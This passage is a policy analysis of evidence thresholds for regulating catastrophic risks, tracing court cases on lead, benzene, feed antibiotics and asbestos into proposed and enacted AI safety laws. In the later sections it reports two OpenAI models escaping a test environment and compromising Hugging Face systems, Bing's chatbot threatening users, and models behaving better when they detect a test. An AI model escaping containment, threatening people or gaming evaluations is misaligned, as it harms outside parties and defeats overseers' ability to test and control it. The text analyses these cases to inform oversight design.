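Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it let engines run at higher compression. By the 1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it. Nobody seriously disputed that large amounts of lead are poisonous, that people can absorb it from the air, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source, so researchers could not isolate the effect of car exhaust. They also had no unexposed group for comparison, and could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses.

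The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973, the agency told refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Additive manufacturers sued. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a panel of judges struck down the rule, holding that the agency had to show that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to much of the population.

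In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and reversed the earlier result by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that "endanger" means something less than actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town that it leaves untouched. He rejected the argument by Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, that the harm must at least be probable. He held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can be enough. This is close to the reasoning behind the break-even probability, although the court did not ask the agency to calculate one.

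Wright relied on *Reserve Mining*, a 1975 case about a company that dumped waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The judges acted on "an acceptable but unproved medical theory" that swallowing the fibres caused cancer. Because the risk was somewhat remote, they gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering it to stop at once. Wright pointed out that the EPA had likewise chosen to reduce lead gradually instead of banning it.

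The decision allowed the agency to draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and preliminary results, as long as it explained those conclusions rationally. It could not act on what Wright called "hunches or wild guesses". The agency had published three reviews of the health evidence, and the last discussed studies on both sides.

The court also let the agency add up exposures from different sources. In Wright's example, a person has 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. He thought neither amount alone would be dangerous, but the total of 60 clearly would be. If the agency had to show that each source was dangerous by itself, it could never regulate any of them. Doctors now consider 30 micrograms dangerous for a child, so scientists at the time had underestimated the harm.

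Refiners largely replaced lead with MTBE, which reduced smog. But McGarity (2019) recounts in *MTBE* that by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country. The 1970 Act required the EPA to consider substitutes before it prohibited an additive, but only whether their emissions would be as harmful, which would not necessarily have led anyone to look at leaking tanks. A low threshold for acting against one hazard therefore makes it more important to examine its replacement.

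In 1977 Congress changed "will endanger" to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", which wrote the court's precautionary reading into the statute.

### Benzene

Benzene is an industrial chemical found in petrol, solvents and detergents. By 1976 government scientists considered it proven that heavy exposure causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then decided to cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. A court blocked its first attempt, an emergency standard, two days before it was due to take effect. OSHA then issued a permanent standard in 1978.

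The agency had little evidence about how exposure at 10 parts per million affected workers. It relied on a general policy of treating any amount of a cancer-causing substance as unsafe unless someone proved otherwise, and therefore setting the limit as low as industry could manage. The agency estimated that compliance would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers. For refineries that made benzene, the cost would be $82,000 for each worker protected.

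The Supreme Court struck down the limit. Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk but few people consider them unsafe. Before setting a standard, the agency had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the standard would reduce it. It had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not". The agency bore this burden because Congress had not shifted it to industry, as it has in some other laws.

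This test sets separate thresholds for the probability of harm and for the agency's confidence that the risk is that high. Stevens thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour. The agency therefore had to be more than 50% sure that the risk was large enough to matter, but it did not have to show that any worker would probably die.

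OSHA might have met that test if it had calculated the risk. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is close to Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. OSHA rejected this estimate and offered none of its own. It adopted the same limit again in 1987 with a quantitative estimate of the risk, so the missing finding delayed the protection by about nine years.

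Only two other justices joined the part of Stevens's opinion that contains the "more likely than not" test. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Powell thought the agency had failed to prove its case and would also have required costs to bear a reasonable relation to benefits, while Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had given the agency too little guidance. Four justices dissented, including Marshall, who in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* accused the plurality of ignoring the statute's plain meaning.

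*Ethyl* and the benzene case conflict less than people often assume. In *Ethyl*, the EPA had also called the danger from leaded petrol a "significant risk", and had examined the evidence for it at length. In the benzene case, OSHA relied instead on a presumption about all carcinogens. Stevens was unwilling to assume, without a clear mandate, that Congress had given an agency such sweeping power over industry. A legislature that wants a regulator to act on weaker evidence should therefore say so explicitly, and still require the regulator to examine the evidence about the particular product.

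### Antibiotics in animal feed

European judges faced a similar problem in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Danish officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council, which represents the member governments, banned virginiamycin as a feed additive anyway. Pfizer, the only company in the world that made it, sued.

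The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that the EU's institutions may act before science has fully demonstrated a risk, but not on the basis of a "purely hypothetical" one. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the concern. The institutions may also reject their expert committee's conclusion if they explain why and cite evidence of at least equal scientific standing. In this case they had used parts of the committee's own report and reports from other scientific bodies.

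The *Pfizer* test is closer to *Ethyl* than to the benzene case. A regulator who had to show that a significant risk probably existed might well have lost, given the committee's conclusions. Judges can still review the evidence under the EU test. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites the legal scholar Geert Van Calster for the view that precaution requires some minimal empirical support, which a court can verify.

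### The greenhouse-gas finding

The EPA later used the wording that Congress adopted in 1977 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. In 2009 it concluded that these emissions contribute to climate change, which "is reasonably anticipated to endanger" public health and welfare (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that this requires two findings, one on whether the pollution is a danger and one on whether the emissions contribute to it. Once the agency has made both findings, it must regulate.

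The Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2009 endangerment finding, proposed repealing it that August, and completed the repeal on February 12, 2026, according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The repeal also removed every federal greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA says that the Clean Air Act never authorised such standards, so the repeal did not depend on showing that the 2009 evidence was too weak.

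The law firm Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards* reports that the EPA now reads the Act as covering only pollution that harms people "through local or regional exposure", and rejects an "attenuated chain of causation" between emissions and harm. In *Ethyl*, by contrast, Wright thought that the section on vehicles allowed "a somewhat attenuated chain of causation" between a car's emissions and the resulting air pollution. His remark does not settle the dispute, because he was discussing an older version of the text and a different link in the causal chain.

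The agency also argued, according to the American Public Power Association's summary, that eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on climate change. In terms of the break-even formula, the agency was claiming that the restriction removes a very small share of the danger. This is a legitimate consideration, but it can defeat every attempt to control a harm with many sources, because each country and industry can say the same about its own share. The court in *Ethyl* rejected this reasoning for lead.

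Massachusetts, California and others challenged the EPA's repeal of its endangerment finding in March 2026. In June, environmental and health groups also objected to the procedure the agency had followed, according to *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026). *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the main challenge was still pending on November 19.

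A low evidence threshold protects a regulator from the objection that the science is incomplete, but not from the objection that the statute covers a different kind of harm. A statute on catastrophic hazards would be harder to reinterpret if it explicitly covered contributions to a harm, and harms that reach their victims through several steps or across borders. If the statute also requires the regulator to issue expensive rules after making a finding, officials who oppose the rules have a strong reason to attack the finding. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by providing that the Commerce Secretary "may" issue an order after making a finding.

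### The wording of the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 U.S. House bill sets different thresholds at different stages. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". "Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody can describe, and "material" probably excludes trivial probabilities, although the bill gives no number. A court might treat "material" much like "significant" in the benzene case. If so, a one-in-a-thousand chance could be enough, and an even smaller chance should be enough for a disaster that might kill millions.

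To issue an emergency order, the Secretary must find that a model "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk, which is a stricter standard than "may present". The finding must state its factual basis and principal reasons. If the Secretary has already published methods for measuring the danger, the finding must also include an assessment that applies them. Wright allowed the EPA to make a policy judgment partly because Congress had dropped a requirement for specific findings from the lead provision. A developer could argue in court that Congress wanted firmer facts here, because this statute requires a written finding with a factual basis.

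The Secretary may act sooner through a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The technical assessment can come later. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define how much evidence is adequate.

Federal contracting rules also use the phrase "adequate evidence", which they define as enough information to support a reasonable belief. An agency can suspend a contractor suspected of fraud on that basis, but barring the contractor for a fixed period usually takes a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct is more likely than not. If a court borrowed the contracting definition of "adequate evidence", the Secretary could win the hearing with a reasonable belief that fell short of 50% confidence. The wording would then require a level of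 confidence close to that in *Ethyl* and *Pfizer*, but would be stricter than either on timing.

### Whether imminence undoes a low threshold

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". These words describe the risk, so the harm need not be close. If a company publishes a model that can help people build a biological weapon, the risk exists as soon as anyone can download it, even if an attack is three years away. If the harm had to be close, the regulator could do nothing until an attack was under way, by which time the model would be on thousands of computers.

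The Supreme Court's interpretation of the hazardous-waste law supports the broader reading. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Court said that the threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later. KFC lost because it had already cleaned up the contaminated soil and was suing for the cost. A regulator could use the same reasoning about present threats against a model that is already available. It would help less against a model still in training, because the danger might depend on abilities the model does not yet have. The word "impending" might cover that case, but a cautious official could reasonably doubt it.

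Imminence is also a poor test for irreversible harm, because the last chance to prevent the harm can come long before the harm itself. Suppose a cracked dam will probably fail when the spring floods arrive in four weeks, and lowering the reservoir takes three weeks. The operator has to start within a week, while the flood is still at least three weeks away. Similarly, if a company plans to publish a model's weights, the regulator has to act before publication, however long the harm takes to follow.

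The imminence requirement keeps officials from using an emergency power to avoid ordinary rulemaking. Congress could keep that protection by defining a risk as imminent if the harm might become impossible to prevent before an ordinary proceeding could finish. The Clean Air Act's emergency section already contains part of this idea, because the EPA can issue an order itself only if it concludes that a lawsuit would take too long. Under this definition, slow harms would still go through rulemaking, but a regulator could use the emergency power for the dam, or for a model whose release was a week away.

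### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Several critics of AI regulation think there is not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions based on catastrophic risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects their arguments and replies to them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimating the probability of disaster from highly capable AI is "not meaningful", because there is no past data to check the estimates against. The investor Martin Casado wants lawmakers to wait until they understand how much danger AI adds beyond that from existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

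These critics have a point about the numbers. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that forecasters can break a catastrophe into steps: whether developers build an AI more capable than people, whether its goals conflict with human interests, and whether it then destroys humanity. Past events give some evidence about each step: machines already beat people at chess, AI systems have misbehaved, and people have wiped out other species. Forecasters can then multiply the probabilities. But if the probability of each step could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. That range includes the 0.4% break-even probability from the earlier example.

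Tokson's better argument is that a lack of precise numbers has never stopped governments from regulating, as with climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater than in those fields, and that regulation would be unjustified if its likely costs exceeded its benefits. Druzin and colleagues add that most experts who warn of an existential threat from AI claim that its probability is unclear and that nobody can rule it out, not that it is probable.

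Another objection, from Casper and colleagues, is that a demand for proof can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish the worst of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. If regulators must have strong evidence before they can require disclosure, a company can avoid regulation by keeping quiet about the dangers it finds.

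A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. Even if it had a one-in-four chance of failing on each flight, it would have had about a 7.5% chance of surviving nine. To show with 95% confidence that a disaster has less than a 0.4% chance of happening each year, an observer would need about 750 years without one. A regulator therefore can't learn whether the danger is below the break-even point by waiting for experience.

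The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone what they call substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do with their systems. But they object to postponing process regulation, which governs how developers work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues propose 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. California, New York and Illinois have since required some of these.

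Bommasani and colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy. They also call for a registry, testing and incident reporting, but don't specify what regulators should do to bring these about. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether these measures should be compulsory. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of extra paperwork negligible next to the possible harm. This is persuasive for registering a model, but an outside assessment of a frontier model can take skilled people weeks, and the cost would matter to a small company.

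### Matching the order to the evidence

These positions are compatible with a graduated scheme, in which the regulator can require a test on weak evidence but needs strong evidence to order a halt.

| Evidence | Order it could justify |
|---|---|
| A plausible route to catastrophe that fits existing science | Testing, record-keeping and access for government researchers |
| A test or incident showing that this product has a dangerous ability, with real doubt about whether it could cause a catastrophe | Limits on who may use the product, for what, or at what scale |
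| Results that support the whole route to catastrophe, and too little time for ordinary procedures | A halt |

A test can be worthwhile on much weaker evidence than a halt because it costs less. In the earlier example, a restriction that cost $2 billion and halved the risk of a $1 trillion disaster broke even when the chance of disaster was 0.4%. Suppose a $20 million test would detect half of all dangerous products, and the regulator would then impose the restriction on those. If the test raised no false alarms, it would be worth running whenever the chance of disaster was above about 0.008%, or 1 in 12,000. If it wrongly flagged 10% of safe products, the cost of restricting them would raise the threshold to about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100.

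Workplace law already has a version of this scheme. The 1978 benzene rule required employers to monitor the air and offer medical examinations once benzene reached half a part per million, but to reduce benzene levels only above one part per million. Nobody challenged the lower trigger, even though the industry fought the limit in the Supreme Court. In the 1980s OSHA lacked enough evidence to limit dust in cottonseed mills, so it dropped the exposure limit there but kept health checks for the workers. The U.S. Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the medical experts had unanimously recommended these checks, partly to gather evidence about the risk.

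The FRONTIER Act contains parts of such a scheme. An official can demand an extra assessment at any time to monitor significant changes in risk, without finding any imminent danger. An emergency order can be limited to certain users or uses, but even a limited order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so a worrying test result without imminent danger would not justify one. The power to demand extra assessments covers only "very large" developers, while emergency orders can apply to any frontier developer. An official could therefore order a start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue to halt, but could not use this power to have the model assessed first.

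Under a graduated scheme, a developer could avoid the stricter orders by obstructing the tests. To discourage this, the statute could shift the burden of proof. If a developer refused a lawful test or withheld its results, the regulator could presume that the product had the suspected ability until the developer showed otherwise. This is reasonably fair because the developer usually has the best access to the evidence, provided that the regulator had a plausible reason to request the test.

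Officials also need permission to skip steps. If a laboratory discovers that a dangerous virus is missing from its freezer, the regulator should not have to commission a study before it closes the building. In other cases, a regulator may keep ordering tests because each one is easier to defend than a decision. It would be harder to delay this way if the results were due by a set date and the regulator then had a fixed time to restrict the product or drop the matter.

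## How warnings reach the regulator and why it may not act

The June 2026 warning about Fable 5 reached the White House because Amazon's chief executive passed it on. Most people who notice a danger have no such access, so a pre-emptive statute needs regular channels for bringing evidence to the regulator. It also needs a way to make the regulator respond, because an agency can know about a hazard for decades without using its powers against it.

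### Who reports what, and how fast

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state AI laws in force. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. New York and Illinois both set the deadline at 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

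| Law | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | Bill |

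Davis Wright Tremaine dates the main duties in Illinois, including incident reporting, from January 1, 2028, a year after the law itself takes effect.

Fifteen days is a long time for software, given that in June the government went from Amazon's warning to an order in about a day. The FRONTIER Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting to the Commerce Department, but it has a drafting flaw. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The U.S. House of Representatives text makes this an exception to the 72-hour duty, so a developer could argue that it replaces the report to the Commerce Department. The department, which can halt the model, might then not hear about the most urgent incidents.

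Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. For earlier notice, California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that developers must share these assessments with the Office of Emergency Services every three months. Companies often use their strongest models internally before selling them, so this may be the only official notice of a model the public has never seen. However, the office receives only a summary written by the developer.

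Outside auditors can check what developers write about themselves. Illinois will require an annual audit, but Skadden explains that the developer sends officials the same redacted copy it publishes. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the White House's December 31 deadline.

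Employees may know about a danger that their company left out of its reports. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The protection covers only people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public, and Illinois will do the same, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

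No one in California who receives warnings through these channels can stop a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 contains no emergency power and does not require a developer who discovers a substantial catastrophic risk to reduce it. California can share incident reports with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), but no federal statute yet requires federal officials to act on them.

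### The Hugging Face incident

Two OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, before OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

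California's SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this incident apparently injured nobody. Illinois copied the condition, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws also cover models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A lawyer could reasonably have advised OpenAI that neither category applied.

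The injury condition excludes near misses, which reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so a developer would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a developer might describe an escape from a badly configured test environment as an ordinary security bug.

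Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve forensic records, including the model's weights. Without these records, investigators may be unable to work out why a model behaved as it did once the developer has retrained or deleted it. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the FRONTIER Act to cover containment too, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

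### Licensed verifiers and the 72-hour referral

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private verifiers, licensed by the government, to find dangers before an incident. Every very large developer would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplement.

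If the verifier determines that inadequate control of a model's risks poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the verifier makes that determination, but the bill sets no deadline for making it, so a verifier with doubts could investigate for weeks without breaking the rule.

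A verifier would also have financial reasons to hesitate. The developer chooses and pays it, and only a handful of companies are large enough to need one, so losing a client would hurt its business. The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. It also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. That immunity covers only losses connected with an actual catastrophe, so if a verifier raised a false alarm and the government halted a harmless model, the developer could apparently still sue. Staying silent would therefore carry less legal risk than raising an alarm. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to referrals made in good faith.

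The licensing rules, by contrast, give verifiers a strong reason to put problems in writing. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This incentive works only if somebody later discovers the problems that verifiers missed.

The referral channel would not open for some time, because the licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment and existing developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Smaller frontier developers would never need one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act keeps the private verifiers, while a draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Government evaluators would not depend on developers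 for their income, but the agency would have to compete with developers for qualified people.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Much of the evidence these channels carry comes from the developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that SB 53 includes no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state Attorney General. A developer could therefore understate a danger for a long time before anyone noticed.

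The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact parts of their published reports to protect trade secrets, safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redactions would be justified, since publishing the details of a danger might increase it, but outside scientists would have to take the developer's conclusions largely on trust. A regulator needs to see the original. The bill would give officials the full text of verifiers' reports on request, but it is unclear whether they would also get the full text of the separate compliance audits. One paragraph gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted audit report, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

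Access to the evidence does not help much if the test results are misleading. AI models sometimes generate text saying that they may be in a test. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in use, and that a test would expose such a model 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. Now suppose that a dangerous model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, and that it detects them in 90% of tests. The test would then expose it only 8% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance of danger only to about 9.3%.

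The effect may be smaller in practice. A model that mentions it might be in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, and it may not change its behaviour as a result. Testers also run many cases and can examine those in which the model did not mention a test, though it might suspect one without saying so. Still, bad results remain strong evidence while good results have become weaker evidence, so a regulator should be slower to clear a model that passes than to investigate one that fails. Records of how a model behaves in a company's everyday work are a useful supplement, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested there.

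### Asbestos and the power that went unused

Better evidence would not have solved the problem of regulating asbestos. By the 1970s doctors had known for years that its fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA ban such a substance only if a ban was the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The agency began work on an asbestos rule in 1979. In 1989 it issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in stages ending in 1997.

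In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, but had not worked out the costs and benefits of intermediate measures, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. It had also not properly examined the substitutes for asbestos. The court was especially concerned that asbestos-free brakes might cause more road deaths.

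The judges also objected to the price. The EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future lives. That is at most about $5 million a life, which was not extravagant, but the cost per life varied widely between products. Banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would have cost $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives over 13 years. The court remarked that more people would die from swallowing toothpicks over the same period.

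The EPA gave up on a general asbestos ban, although it could have tried again with a better-supported rule, as OSHA did after losing the benzene case. For the next 25 years, the EPA did not complete a ban on any other existing chemical under the same section. Officials had lost after a decade of work on a substance whose dangers nobody seriously disputed, so they had little reason to expect success with a less notorious one.

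American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 1,000 tonnes a year by 2016, largely because sick workers sued and the public became afraid of it. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Liability therefore achieved much of what regulation could have, but only after a great many people had inhaled the fibres. Mesothelioma typically appears decades after exposure, and the EPA still links asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year.

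In 2016 Congress amended the Act to remove the "least burdensome" requirement, make the EPA judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and set deadlines for evaluating chemicals and regulating the dangerous ones. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported, and gave some chlorine manufacturers up to 12 years to stop using it. Industry groups challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, which could have taken about 30 months, but in July it dropped that plan and the case resumed.

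### Why agencies neglect rare disasters

A disaster that has not happened has no victims who can sue and lobby, as the visible victims of asbestos could. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, observes that most of the people at risk from a global catastrophe live in other countries or have not been born, so they cannot vote for the politicians who oversee an agency. The companies that a restriction would affect, however, already exist, know what they would lose and can afford lawyers.

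The risk of blame also favours inaction. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. An official who serves for four years and does nothing has about a 96% chance of seeing no disaster while in office. If the official halts the technology, the costs begin at once, and even a justified halt looks like a false alarm because the disaster never happens. Officials who approve medicines often face the opposite pressure, since a patient harmed by an approved drug is easier to identify than one who died waiting for it.

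Procedure adds to the imbalance. An agency that makes a rule has to collect data, answer comments and defend itself in court, while an agency that does nothing has none of these duties. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the costs and benefits of major rules that agencies propose, but nobody has to calculate the cost of going without a rule that was never proposed. Livermore thinks this matters more than flaws in the calculations, which can be serious. For example, at a 5% discount rate, a trillion-dollar harm 500 years from now is valued at about $25 today.

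Regulators also have to fit new hazards in alongside their existing work. Phillips-Robins notes that about a third of agency rules carry out explicit instructions from Congress and most of the rest are routine updates to older rules. A danger that doesn't clearly belong to any one agency may have no official responsible for it, and Livermore gave advanced AI as an example in 2022. The FRONTIER Act would fill that gap by creating an Under Secretary for AI Security, but only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order. The Secretary also runs a department whose main job is to promote American business.

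Some economists expect agencies to regulate too much rather than too little. William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials seek ever larger budgets and powers. If he is right, cost-benefit review would be the right remedy. Livermore replies that a larger budget barely raises an agency head's salary and brings more hostile scrutiny, and that some appointees would rather shrink their agencies. He does not claim that agencies are always passive. The Fable 5 halt shows that officials can act within a day when a danger is vivid and the person reporting it is powerful. They are more likely to neglect hazards described in routine reports.

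### Making a regulator respond

A referral does not oblige the regulator to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could receive a verifier's referral and never answer it. Transport law is stricter: the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and must give reasons for any refusal. For an imminent catastrophic risk, Congress could give the Commerce Secretary a few days to issue an order, require a test or send Congress signed, written reasons for doing neither. This would stop the Secretary from avoiding blame by not responding.

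A regulator's duty to respond to warnings has to be hard to avoid. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, once the EPA has information suggesting a significant risk of serious or widespread harm from cancer, it has 180 days to start regulating or explain why the risk is not unreasonable. But the agency decides whether the information meets that test. In 1982 it decided that formaldehyde did not qualify, although rats that inhaled it had developed nasal cancer. It reversed that decision in 1984, after environmental and health groups sued. If the duty began when a referral arrived, the regulator would have less room to avoid it by deciding that the evidence was insufficient.

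Deadlines make such duties easier to enforce. Livermore calls the courts' power to compel delayed action "nearly a dead letter", because judges generally use it only where the duty is clear and leaves the agency no discretion. A statutory deadline comes much closer to meeting that condition, but it does not guarantee speed. The amended chemicals law normally allows two years between an evaluation and a final rule, and the chrysotile ban took more than three. A lawsuit over a missed deadline can also take months, which is acceptable for a slow poison but too long if a model is about to go on sale.

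Petitions let outsiders put a hazard on the agency's agenda. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused in 2003, the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007, and the endangerment finding followed in 2009. That took ten years, and Livermore notes that courts usually defer heavily to an agency that rejects a petition. The chemicals law helps petitioners more by requiring the EPA to answer within 90 days. Campaigners used it in 2018 to ask for better reporting of asbestos imports and uses. The agency refused, a judge ruled against it in 2020, and the EPA issued a reporting rule in 2023. Petitions are therefore a reasonable way to fill gaps in ordinary rules, but they are too slow for urgent warnings.

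A central office could also prompt agencies that have overlooked a danger. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking agencies to consider particular measures. Livermore thinks the most successful was probably one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with trans fat labels on food. He proposes a government-wide review, led by OIRA, to identify catastrophic risks and measures worth their cost, with suggestions invited from the public. Phillips-Robins proposes that each relevant agency send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the risks in its field and proposals for reducing them.

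Both proposals depend on a president who cares about the subject and on an office that Livermore describes as already badly overstretched. A prompt letter is only a request. An annual plan would be far too slow for an emergency, but it could reveal dangers that no agency has the power to stop, which Congress needs to know about before an emergency begins.

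## How an emergency stop order works, step by step

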